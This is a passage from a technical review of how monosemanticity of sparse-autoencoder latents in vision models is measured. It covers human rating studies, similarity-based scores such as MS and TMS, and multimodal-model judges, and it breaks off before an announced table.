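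Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer latents responded to abstract things that took raters a lot of effort to identify, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. A vanishing point is arguably a single concept, so a low rating here may mean that the latent was hard to name rather than that it mixed several concepts.

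The ratings also depend on what the raters see. Most vision work shows only the images that activate a latent most. These displays also marked the most activating patch and gave the most activating class, which made the latents much easier to interpret. For example, one latent in the first layer fires on L-shaped corners, but only when they sit neatly within the patch grid. Someone who saw only whole photographs would be unlikely to notice this and might well call the latent polysemantic.

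A single rating of "interpretable" combines how easy the common theme is to understand with whether the images contain several distinct themes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes separate measures for these, called clarity and polysemanticity, and tests in user studies whether each matches human perception. A latent for vanishing points would have low clarity despite its low polysemanticity, and a latent for parrots and rulers might have high polysemanticity even though both themes are obvious.

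Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a small study with four human raters and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, on 100 strongly activating latents from a transcoder (a close variant of an SAE) trained on the image encoder DINOv3. For each latent, the raters saw a two-by-two grid of generated images rather than photographs, without knowing which of three methods had produced them. MACO adjusts pixels directly to raise the latent's activation. DiffExplainer searches for a prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images. EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues' own method, uses the latent's activation to steer a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise.

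Each rater described what the four images had in common and scored how clearly the images showed it. A score of 1 meant that no shared concept was visible or the images were too unclear, and 4 meant that the concept was very clear. The table gives each rater's mean score.

| Method | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human 3 | Human 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
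| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest mean, but their ratings otherwise varied widely. Human 3 saw almost no shared concept in any of the MACO grids, while human 1 scored them nearly as high as the EnergyDPS grids. Human 2 barely distinguished between the methods. Four raters put MACO second and two put it last. The AI models' ratings fall within the human range for every method, but this is a weak test because the human ratings differ so much. The human averages in Zhou and colleagues' summary differ slightly from the unweighted means of these columns (1.92 rather than 2.02 for MACO, for example), perhaps because some raters skipped some grids.

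People can agree that there is a concept without agreeing on what it is, so Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the raters' descriptions varied. They turned the descriptions into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and gave more weight to those with higher scores. The variance was 0.2505 for EnergyDPS, 14% lower than the 0.2917 for MACO. All the raters scored EnergyDPS highest, but their descriptions were only modestly closer together for it than for MACO.

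The study compares ways of producing images, not ways of producing latents, and the difference between methods is large. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 alone scored EnergyDPS images for 100 neurons and 100 latents. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the latents 2.90, and 28% of neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of latents. GPT-5.4's mean score for the same latents was 0.81 higher with EnergyDPS than with MACO, a larger difference than the 0.66 between neurons and latents. Ratings of generated images therefore can't be compared with ratings of photographs, or even with ratings of images from another generator.

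Generated images can also hide part of what a latent responds to. Zhou and colleagues steered EnergyDPS towards different activation levels for one latent. At lower levels, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At the highest levels, they always showed a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. A rater who saw only images from the highest level would reasonably write "tennis ball" and give the latent a 4.

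### Agreement, chance and cost

Guessing gives 50% in the two-choice designs, but rating scales have no known chance level. A mean of 2.9 out of 4 is hard to interpret unless the same people also rate something that should score badly, such as neurons or grids of random images. Blind raters in the 2025 study of vision transformers had neurons for comparison, but Zhou and colleagues' human raters did not. People are quite good at finding something in common between any four pictures, so this kind of control matters more for images than the simple task suggests.

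Some designs also show disagreement between raters more clearly than others. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the mean scores show it, and it is large enough that one person's score means little. Pach and colleagues take a majority vote of three workers, which hides how often the workers were split. The prediction task asks 30 people about each unit, but the margin of error is still wide. If 24 of the 30 are right, the unit scores 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.90. Such scores can separate the best units from the worst, but most units in between will be hard to rank.

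Comparing two grids is the cheapest design. Pach and colleagues paid workers two cents per answer, or $60 for all 3,000 answers. Klindt and colleagues put the cost of the study on nine image models at $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, an older classifier, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or about 12 cents per response and $3.60 per unit. Some of the difference in price is unavoidable because the participants have to learn the task first and study up to 20 images.

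Testing a whole dictionary for CLIP's 768-dimensional output with an expansion factor of 64 would cost about $175,000 at $3.60 per latent. Comparing two dictionaries would cost much less, because a random sample from each is enough to estimate its mean. Two samples of 200 latents would cost about $1,400. The cheaper grid comparison could also pair random latents from one dictionary with random latents from the other, but it would show only which dictionary has the more focused images, not whether either one's latents are monosemantic.

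## Scoring a latent by how similar its images are

Having people compare image sets for every latent in a large dictionary costs too much. A program can approximate this comparison if it has a vector for each image, a measure of how close two vectors are, and a rule for how much each image counts. Pach and colleagues built their MonoSemanticity score (MS) this way, and several later scores modify it or are meant to fix its faults.

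### From pairs of images to one number

The simplest approach would be to compare a fixed number of top-activating images, say 16. Pach and colleagues decided against this because latents differ in how specialised they are, so no single number suits them all. Instead, every image in a large evaluation set counts according to how strongly it activates the latent. With the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the calculation has four steps:

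1. A separate encoder, normally DINOv2, turns each image into an embedding. The similarity s of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.
2. The latent's activations a are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a} .$$

3. Each pair of images gets a weight, which is the product of its two rescaled activations.
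4. MS is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m} .$$

Suppose a latent has activations of 5 and 4 on two photographs of parrots, 1 on a photograph of a ruler, and 0 on everything else. The rescaled activations are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, then

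$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.16 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16} \approx 0.65 .$$

Without the ruler, MS would be 0.9. So even a weak response to something unrelated lowers the score.

The formula also has a geometric reading. If u is an image's embedding scaled to length 1, some algebra gives

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n u_n \rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\left(\sum_n \tilde a_n\right)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2} .$$

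When many images activate the latent, the subtracted terms have little effect, and MS is close to the squared length of the latent's weighted average embedding. This average is longer when the embeddings point in similar directions, because scattered embeddings mostly cancel out. This version also takes much less computation, because it avoids going through 1.25 billion pairs of images.

### Two formulas with the same name

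In the preprint of their paper, Pach and colleagues wrote the last step differently. They divided by the number of ordered pairs, N(N − 1), where N is the size of the whole image set:

$$\mathrm{MS}_{\text{preprint}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm} .$$

The difference changes what the score measures. If only the two parrot images activate the latent, at 1 and 0.8, and their similarity is 0.9, the published formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 0.9, however many inactive images the set contains. The preprint formula gives 2 × 0.72 / 12 = 0.12 with N = 4, and about 0.0000014 with N = 1,000.

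Dividing by N(N − 1) roughly multiplies the published score by the square of the latent's average rescaled activation, which favors latents that fire often. A latent that fires at full strength on 500 of 1,000 images, with an average similarity of only 0.05, would score 0.0125, thousands of times the parrot latent's score.

Pach and colleagues almost certainly used the published formula throughout. The preprint and the published paper give the same best scores for CLIP. Some of these scores are 1.00, which a sparse latent could not reach if the sum were divided by N(N − 1).

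Chiaburu and colleagues, however, give the denominator as N(N − 1), and their mean scores range from 0.0004 to 0.106. They compare these with values of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 from Pach and colleagues and note that their own SAEs learned from patches rather than whole images. The difference in denominator alone could account for much of the gap.

They tested three kinds of SAE, in which about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of latents were active on a patch. The sparser the SAE, the lower its mean score, in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset. Pach and colleagues found the opposite. Lower scores for sparser SAEs are what one would expect from a formula that rewards frequent firing.

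Taking the maximum over patches further complicates the comparison because it makes a latent active on more images, which tends to raise the N(N − 1) score but could lower the published one. Comparing these latents with those of Pach and colleagues would require recalculating the scores with the published formula. Until someone does this, the reported weak correlations between MS and other scores are poor evidence against MS as published.

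### Scores for CLIP dictionaries

The table shows Pach and colleagues' results for Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer of CLIP ViT-L, with K = 20 and DINOv2 as the separate encoder. The third column is the average number of validation images that activate a latent, which follows from L0 and the width.

| Expansion factor | Latents | Images per latent | Best MS | Mean MS | Worst MS | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
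| ×1 | 768 | 1,302 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| ×2 | 1,536 | 648 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 71.6% |
| ×4 | 3,072 | 322 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 74.1% |
| ×8 | 6,144 | 162 | 0.93 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 76.0% |
| ×16 | 12,288 | 82 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 77.6% |
| ×64 | 49,152 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 78.2% |

CLIP's neurons all score 0.01. The ×1 dictionary has as many latents as the layer has neurons, and about 90% of those latents score higher than 0.01, so extra width can't explain the improvement.

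The best score rises to 1.00 at ×64, but the mean peaks at ×4 and by ×64 has fallen below its value at ×1. Pach and colleagues point out that the number of latents above any given score keeps growing with width, even as their share of the dictionary shrinks. A researcher looking for a few clean latents might therefore prefer the wide dictionary, though a latent picked from it at random is likely to score lower than one from a narrower dictionary.

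The best score is a poor summary. It is the maximum of a sample that grows from 768 latents to 49,152, so it would tend to rise even if the typical latent stayed the same. At ×64, it is 1.00 for both kinds of SAE in all five layers that Pach and colleagues tested, including layer 11, where the mean is only 0.03.

A latent can also easily get a near-perfect score by accident. If it fires on exactly two images, their weight cancels out of the formula and MS equals their similarity, which is close to 1 for near-duplicate photographs. If it fires on only one image, the formula divides zero by zero and there is no score. In the ×64 dictionary, the average latent fires on only 23 validation images, and since some latents fire far more often than others, many must fire on fewer.

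The worst scores are good evidence that such latents exist. The squared length in the geometric formula can't be negative, so a latent that fires equally on n images can't score below −1/(n − 1). With unequal activations, the same limit holds if n is replaced by the effective number of images,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n \tilde a_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \tilde a_n^2} .$$

A score of −0.12 is therefore possible only if the effective number of images is below ten. The lowest score in the ×64 dictionary comes from a latent with very few images, and the highest may well too. Reporting the effective number next to each MS would show which scores are based on few images, and requiring a minimum of about 20 would remove the worst cases.

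Pach and colleagues also varied the sparsity:

| K | Best MS | Mean MS | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

The caption to these results gives an expansion factor of 16, but the values for K = 20 match those for the ×1 dictionary in the previous table, so the results probably come from dictionaries with 768 latents. If so, the average latent fires on about 59 validation images at K = 1 and about 3,260 at K = 50. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so these counts are equivalent to about one class and 65 classes of images, respectively.

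Firing on fewer images can't fully explain the higher scores at K = 1, because the ×16 dictionary with K = 20 has a similar number of images per latent (82) but a mean score of only 0.19, about half as high. A more likely reason is that MS compares whole images. At K = 1, about one latent has to represent each picture, which is much like sorting pictures into clusters, while at K = 20 separate latents can represent the animal, the background and the lighting. Two pictures that share only their lighting have dissimilar embeddings, so a lighting latent would score badly even if it represented nothing else.

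### What dense neurons score

The score of 0.01 for CLIP's neurons is almost no evidence of how polysemantic they are. Pach and colleagues report a mean of 0.0135 for the last layer, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 across 768 neurons, and the same mean for the other four layers. It would be very odd for thousands of neurons to be polysemantic to almost exactly the same degree.

This happens because most images get a substantial weight. A neuron has some activation on every image, positive or negative, and rescaling turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1, which leaves most images somewhere in the middle. When the weights are nearly uniform, or vary with little relation to what the images show, MS reduces to the average similarity of all pairs in the image set, which is about 0.01 for DINOv2 embeddings of ImageNet.

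Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 parrots and 0.5 on the other 49,950 images. Its top 16 images would all be parrots. But pairs of parrots make up only about four millionths of the total weight, so its MS would be the same as any other neuron's. The gap between 0.01 for neurons and 0.16 for the ×1 dictionary therefore reflects both how sparse a unit is and whether its strong activations share a concept. A fairer comparison would first make the neurons sparse, for example by keeping only the 20 most active on each image. Paulo and colleagues did something similar when they compared neurons with latents in a language model.

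*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this baseline a name, the uniform level, meaning the score of a feature that fires equally on everything. The paper applies MS to SAEs for satellite data, where each input is a patch of land 640 metres across. Raw dimensions of the embeddings scored at the uniform level, and so did the components found by two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The same happened with GeoMS, a variant that replaces visual similarity with closeness on the map:

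$$s = \exp(-\text{distance} / 500\ \text{km}) .$$

Two patches in the same place have a GeoMS similarity of 1, and two patches 500 km apart have one of 0.37.

As a control, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings* tested SAEs with a frozen decoder. These reached 83–87% of the trained SAEs' MS above the uniform level, and 69–81% of their GeoMS. Much of the score apparently comes from having a sparse code, whether or not training has adjusted the dictionary's directions.

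### Anisotropy and the choice of encoder

When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model as the separate encoder, the score of the same neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48. CLIP's embeddings are *anisotropic*, meaning they tend to point in similar directions. Even two unrelated photographs have a fairly high similarity, so the uniform level is high.

Filus and Pokuciński measured this on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The average similarity of two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.52 for CLIP. They also computed MS for SAEs on all three models, using each model in turn as the separate encoder. As the encoder, CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever model the SAE came from. An MS of 0.5 would be excellent with DINOv3 but below the uniform level with CLIP.

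Anisotropy changes the scale of MS a great deal but probably affects the ranking of latents much less. If every similarity rose by the same amount, every MS would rise by that amount too, leaving the ranking unchanged. In the user study, MS from CLIP agreed with people's choices about as often as MS from DINOv2.

A simple correction is to subtract the uniform level u and divide by what remains of the scale:

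$$\mathrm{MS}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\mathrm{MS} - u}{1 - u} .$$

For the ×4 Matryoshka dictionary, the raw means are 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. The corrected means are 0.22 and 0.27, which are fairly close for such a crude correction. The correction can't remove every difference, because encoders also differ in which images they represent as similar.

Comparing image models requires scoring them all with the same separate encoder, or at least correcting for differences between encoders. Chiaburu and colleagues used a different encoder for each model. They scored SAEs for a supervised vision transformer with SigLIP, SAEs for DINOv2 with that vision transformer, and SAEs for SigLIP with DINOv2. On their ImageNet subset, the plain SAEs scored 0.0808 for the supervised transformer, 0.0059 for DINOv2 and 0.0033 for SigLIP. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images and text and probably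 has a high uniform level, so the supervised model's apparent lead may come mostly from SigLIP's embeddings.

The uniform level also depends on the images. For every SAE and encoder they tested, Chiaburu and colleagues got their highest MS on CUB, which contains only birds. Two random bird photographs are more alike than two random ImageNet photographs, so even a latent that fired on every image would score higher on CUB.

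*Beyond the Hard Budget* scores each SAE with the encoder it was trained on. This has the advantage of measuring similarity in the space that the SAE is supposed to explain, but it is partly circular. The SAE rebuilds each embedding as a sum of directions, so two images with the same strongly active latent share a component, which tends to make their embeddings similar. A separate encoder provides a more independent test. The paper reports the median MS as well as the mean, which is useful because a few latents with only two images each can score 1 and raise the mean.

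### Broad latents and mixed latents

A more basic problem with MS is that a latent can get a low score either because it mixes several concepts or because its one concept is broad. No choice of encoder will solve this, because an average similarity doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A made-up example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two images of parrots or two images of rulers, 0.1 between two images of striped things, and 0 between unrelated images. The scores below assume that each latent fires on many images, except in the near-duplicate case.

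| The latent fires on | One concept? | MS |
|---|---|---|
| two near-duplicates | Undecidable | about 1 |
| parrots | Yes | 0.60 |
| parrots, and equally many unrelated images at a tenth of the strength | Depends on the threshold | 0.50 |
| parrots or rulers, equally often and strongly | No | 0.30 |
| parrots, and ten times as many unrelated images at a tenth of the strength | Depends on the threshold | 0.15 |
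| striped things | Yes, if textures count | 0.10 |

The latent for parrots or rulers scores three times as high as the latent for stripes. It would also score above the ×4 dictionary's mean of 0.23.

This happens with real latents too. Filus and Pokuciński describe a DINOv3 latent whose top images show animals, textures, boats and food. It had an MS of about 0.3, slightly higher than a latent that mixed only islands and musical instruments.

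There is also evidence that general latents score lower. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, with nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents. The sizes match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. To measure how specific each latent was, they took its top 16 images and found the lowest taxonomic level that each pair shared. Latents in the larger dictionaries were generally more specific and had a higher MS. The three latents in the smallest dictionary averaged 0.06, while those found only in the largest averaged 0.24. Pach and colleagues take this as confirmation that the most specialised latents are at the lowest levels, which is fair. But it also means that a good latent for "plant" would score lower than a mediocre one for a single family of beetles.

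The individual similarities contain more information than their average. For the mixed latent, which fires on parrots or rulers, half of the pairs have a similarity around 0.6 and the other half around 0. For the broad latent, which fires on stripes, nearly all the pairs would be close to 0.1. A histogram of the similarities would often separate the two kinds of latent with little extra computation.

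If the images have class labels, these can help in assessing a latent's weak activations. *Beyond the Hard Budget* reports two purity scores based on the most common class among the images that activate a latent. Binary purity is the share of activating images in that class, and weighted purity is the same share with each image weighted by its activation. A latent that fires on ten parrots with activation 1 and on ten boats with activation 0.1 has a binary purity of 0.5 and a weighted purity of 0.91. When weighted purity is much higher than binary purity, the latent's strong activations are mostly on one class, while its weaker ones include many images from other classes.

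### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński tried to do without a separate encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) follows the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two objects in terms of the features they share and the features that only one of them has. Here an image's features are the SAE latents whose activation on it exceeds their training average. If A and B are the sets of latents active on two images, their similarity is

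$$T(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|} .$$

Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1 in all their experiments, so T is the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. The TMS of a latent is the average of T over pairs of images on which it is active. They sample up to 1,000 pairs per latent, though in one dictionary they tested, 50 pairs gave the same mean to three decimal places.

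Suppose a latent for wings is active on two photographs of birds. One also activates latents for beaks, feathers and sky, and the other activates latents for beaks, feathers and branches. The photographs share three of the five latents active on either, so T is 0.6. Now add a photograph of an aeroplane, which activates latents for wings, metal and runways. It shares one of six latents with each bird, so the average over the three pairs falls to 0.31. The latent responds to wings in all three photographs, but its score drops by nearly half because the wings appear alongside different things.

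The opposite error, a high score for a mixed latent, is more worrying. If a latent fires on boats in some harbour photographs and gulls in others, its TMS will be high because the photographs share latents for water, sky and quays. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that the score relies on concepts occurring together in a sensible way, as they often do in natural photographs. They suggest also checking the variance of the embeddings of the images that activate a latent. But for embeddings of length 1, this variance is 1 minus the squared length of their average, which is nearly 1 minus an unweighted MS. The check therefore brings back the embeddings that TMS was meant to avoid, and it wouldn't necessarily catch the harbour latent, since harbour scenes may have similar embeddings too.

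TMS also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If the SAE had ten copies of the wings latent, the two birds would share 12 of 14 latents and T would rise from 0.6 to 0.86, even though what the latent responds to hasn't changed. Sparsity affects TMS too. Any two images that activate a latent share at least that latent. In a TopK SAE with K = 10, at most 19 latents can be active across the two images, so TMS can't fall below 1/19, or about 0.05. With K = 64 the minimum is 1/127, or about 0.01. Filus and Pokuciński found clearly higher scores at K = 10 in their TopK SAEs, and this minimum must account for some of the difference.

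How closely TMS follows MS depends on the model. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs for each of three models and computed the rank correlation between the two scores across latents, using each model as its own encoder for MS:

| Model | Average similarity | Correlation, K = 10 | Correlation, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
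| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.54 | 0.78 to 0.90 |

They attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to anisotropy. This can't be the main reason, because CLIP's embeddings are equally anisotropic at K = 64, where the two scores agree as well as they do for DINOv3. Agreement may be weaker at K = 10 because those CLIP dictionaries are worse. Classifiers that used their latents to recognise the 100 classes were right 56–72% of the time, compared with at least 84% for CLIP dictionaries with a larger K.

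Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether either score predicts how much a classifier's accuracy falls when latents are deleted. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's latents, deleted the latents that mattered most for a class, and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. SAEs with higher average scores generally showed larger drops. When they deleted four latents, the correlation between the drop and average TMS was 0.86 for CLIP, 0.88 for DINOv3 and 0.62 for BLIP2. The correlations with average MS were 0.65, 0.89 and 0.75.

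These correlations are high, but each is based on only 18 SAEs that differ in K. With K = 10, four latents can be 40% of those active on an image, so deleting them is likely to do more damage than at K = 64. A low K also tends to raise both scores. Sparsity alone could therefore produce much of the correlation, and a comparison among SAEs with the same K would be more convincing. TMS takes little compute and can serve as a second check where no good separate encoder exists, but it isn't clearly better than MS with an encoder like DINOv2.

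### Scoring groups of latents

MS can also be adapted to score groups of latents. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first one, so that latents for trucks and jeeps, for example, could be grouped under a parent latent for vehicles. To test the groups, they introduced Hierarchical Mono-Semanticity (HMS). Each first-level latent gets a vector R, the average embedding of the images weighted by their activations. The HMS of a parent with m children is the average cosine similarity between the children's vectors:

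$$\mathrm{HMS} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{u<v} \frac{R_u \cdot R_v}{\lVert R_u \rVert\,\lVert R_v \rVert} .$$

Zhao and colleagues applied it to three multimodal language models and four image datasets. Their method had the highest mean HMS in all 12 combinations, from 0.74 to 0.99, and Matryoshka SAEs usually came second.

HMS doesn't test whether the children are monosemantic. A latent's MS is roughly the squared length of its weighted average embedding, and HMS divides by that length. Two latents that fire evenly on every image would both have the dataset's average embedding as their vector, so their similarity would be close to 1 even though their MS would be at the uniform level. Duplicate latents would also get a perfect score. For Qwen3-VL, the new method's median HMS was 1.000 on both ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Distinct concepts such as trucks and jeeps shouldn't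 have identical average embeddings, so many of these groups may consist of latents that fire on nearly the same images.

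## Language models and multimodal models as judges of image latents

Similarity scores have trouble with a broad latent, such as one for stripes, because the images that activate it may otherwise look very different. A judge that works with words could do better, since it can name the concept "stripes" and be tested on whether it correctly predicts which new images activate the latent. Simulation and detection use this kind of test for text latents. For an image latent, the judge also needs access to the image. Researchers have tried captions, the images themselves, and an encoder altered to behave as if the latent were active.

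### Captions as a bridge

Chiaburu and colleagues turn the images into text and then run the simulation procedure almost unchanged:

1. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and the chatbot LLaVA 1.5 writes a caption for each of the 16 cells. The prompt asks for textures, shapes and colours.
2. They average the latent's patch activations within each cell and rescale them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
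3. A language model from Google's Gemma family reads the captions and activations for five top images (80 cells) and states the common concept in one sentence.
4. The same model reads this sentence and the captions of ten new images, five of them strongly activating and five random, and predicts an activation for each of the 160 cells.
5. The correlation between predicted and true activations is the latent's score.

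For a plain SAE on DINOv2, tested on bird photographs, the mean score was 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter judge. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the mean score fell to −0.01. The captions must contain information about what activates the latents, since a judge that only predicted typical activation values would have scored about the same with or without shuffling. But this control can't show how much the captions leave out, or whether a high-scoring latent stands for one concept.

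One of their own examples suggests that a latent can score highly even when its explanation is incomplete. Gemma explained a latent as responding to green vegetation, and the latent scored 0.76, about twice the average. But one of the cells Gemma had read showed blue sky and clouds. Its activation was 6, as high as that of a cell showing a green leaf and higher than that of one showing grass. The latent may be mixed, or it may respond to something broader, such as the setting behind a bird, but the explanation is incomplete in either case.

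With Gemma 4 as the judge, the mean score rose from 0.20 with 2 billion parameters to 0.33 with 4 billion, then levelled off at 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion. The older Gemma 3 scored 0.23 with 4 billion parameters and 0.33 with 12 billion. If the judge's reasoning were the main limit, the largest model should have scored highest. Above 4 billion parameters, the captions or the latents themselves are more likely to be the main limit.

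The captions may well omit what a latent responds to. On DINOv2, a cell covers 16 patches, so if a latent fires only on a bird's eye, its activation there is averaged with those of 15 neighbouring patches, and the caption may mention only feathers. Captions are even less likely to identify a latent for Brazil or for crashes, because a description of the textures in a sixteenth of the picture rarely reveals either. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that captioning loses information, and that a low score can come from the captioner, explainer or simulator as well as from the latent.

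They also found that the most common words in the explanations were fairly generic. This may be partly because they scored only the 200 latents with the highest average activation in each dictionary of 12,288, after removing those that fired too rarely. Latents active on so many images are probably broader than most. Mean scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 for TopK SAEs, from 0.15 to 0.35 for plain SAEs, and from 0.28 to 0.43 for matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time and were by far the sparsest of the three.

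In the last layer, DINOv2's own neurons averaged 0.28 on the bird photographs, against 0.35 for the plain SAE's latents. In layer 2, both averaged 0.30, but the neurons' average covers only 19 of the 200 neurons. The other 181 had no score because their true and predicted activations were all zero.

### A survey on two latents

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared Gemma with people. Participants saw five top images for each of two latents, with the activation of every cell marked as low, medium or high. They wrote what they thought the concept was and filled in the activations for ten new images. Gemma had explained one latent as tree branches and the other as water, and most participants gave similar answers.

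For each test image, Chiaburu and colleagues calculated how well Gemma's predictions matched the true activations, and did the same for the participants' predictions. Six of the 20 images didn't activate the latent anywhere, which left 14. Across these, Gemma's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. So Gemma tended to do well on the same images as the participants, though the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

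This is almost no evidence about whether the score ranks latents as people would, because the survey covered only two latents. Both Gemma and the participants did better on water (0.88 and 0.63) than on branches (0.66 and 0.51), but two rankings of two items agree half the time by chance. Neither latent was obviously polysemantic, so the survey couldn't test whether the score drops when people see several concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues also excluded five of the 21 participants because their explanations were missing or too vague. This is reasonable for measuring how well people simulate, but it removes the people who found the latents hardest to interpret.

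A better survey would need much more of participants' time. They took 25 minutes on average to judge the two latents, so 16 people would need about 170 hours in total to judge 50. Even then, a correlation of 0.6 across those 50 latents would have a confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.75.

### Judges that see the images

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, showed the images directly to the judge. Their SAE was in the language-model part of the chatbot LLaVA-NeXT, which receives image patches as tokens, so its latents aren't strictly those of an image encoder. For each latent, they took the five images with the highest average activation, blacked out the inactive patches, and asked the judge, a larger multimodal model, what the remaining patches had in common. They allowed it to answer that it could find no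 explanation.

A language model shortened each explanation to a phrase such as "train tracks", and a segmentation model outlined whatever in the image matched the phrase. The explanation's score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the outline and the latent's active patches, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The score averaged 0.20 over 5,000 latents, ranging from 0.10 for colours to 0.39 for materials. The baseline score, on random images, was 0.005. This baseline is probably far too easy to beat, since a sparse latent is inactive on most random images and so leaves nothing for the outline to overlap.

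Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and human experts whether the explanations fitted the active regions. GPT-4o accepted 89% of 600 explanations, and the experts accepted 75% of 60. Because the experts judged so few, their true acceptance rate could reasonably be anywhere from 63% to 84%, but GPT-4o still looks too lenient. For two of the six kinds of concept, the experts accepted only 60% of explanations while GPT-4o accepted at least 90%.

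Using a multimodal model to name latents has since become common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.5 to label each latent from its top 25 images. Labeling is only the first half of the procedure, because a label has to make correct predictions before it counts as evidence that the latent is monosemantic.

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) splits the judge's work into two steps. A multimodal model describes the visible region of each masked image separately, and a language model then summarises the descriptions. At layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL, a chatbot that accepts images, this produced a summary for 98.8% of latents, compared with 66.4% when one multimodal model did both steps at once. For a latent that fires on Big Ben, the two-step method gave "tall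 ornate clock tower with pointed spire", while the one-step method found no common characteristic.

The two-step summary is clearly better in that case, but the percentages include every latent that got a summary, even a wrong one. For a latent that mixes parrots and rulers, "no common characteristic" is the correct answer, and a judge that finds a theme in 98.8% of latents may be finding some that aren't there. The choice of images makes this more likely, because Liao and colleagues rank a latent's images by its activation multiplied by how well the active patches match one coherent region. The ranking is meant to filter out noise from polysemantic activations, which helps with naming the main concept but hides the polysemanticity that a monosemanticity score should detect.

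Their latents also respond to text, so each latent's image summary can be checked against its text summary. At layer 5, the language model judged the two consistent for only 29% of the plain SAE's latents that had both. One latent from their improved SAE fires on pugs in images and on the word "umpire" in text, so it would look monosemantic from either summary alone.

### Choosing between two similar images

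*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, similar to the task that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people. GPT-5.6-Terra received an explanation of a latent and two new images, and had to choose which image activates the latent more. The two images had very similar embeddings, but the latent's activation on one was at most 15% of its activation on the other. The test covered 1,000 latents for each of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, with five image pairs per latent. It excluded latents that fire on more than 0.1% of images or have more than 20% of their activation on backgrounds.

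The judge got one of several kinds of evidence. The simplest was a sentence that the same model had written after seeing the top images. Another was the top images themselves, with the active regions marked. A larger set added images with low activation, and the fullest set also included edited images. Gu and colleagues made these edits by turning the latent up or down in an image's patch vectors and using a decoder to convert the result back into a picture. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for DINOv3 latents, where guessing would give 50%. NABirds and CUB contain only birds, and Cars contains only cars.

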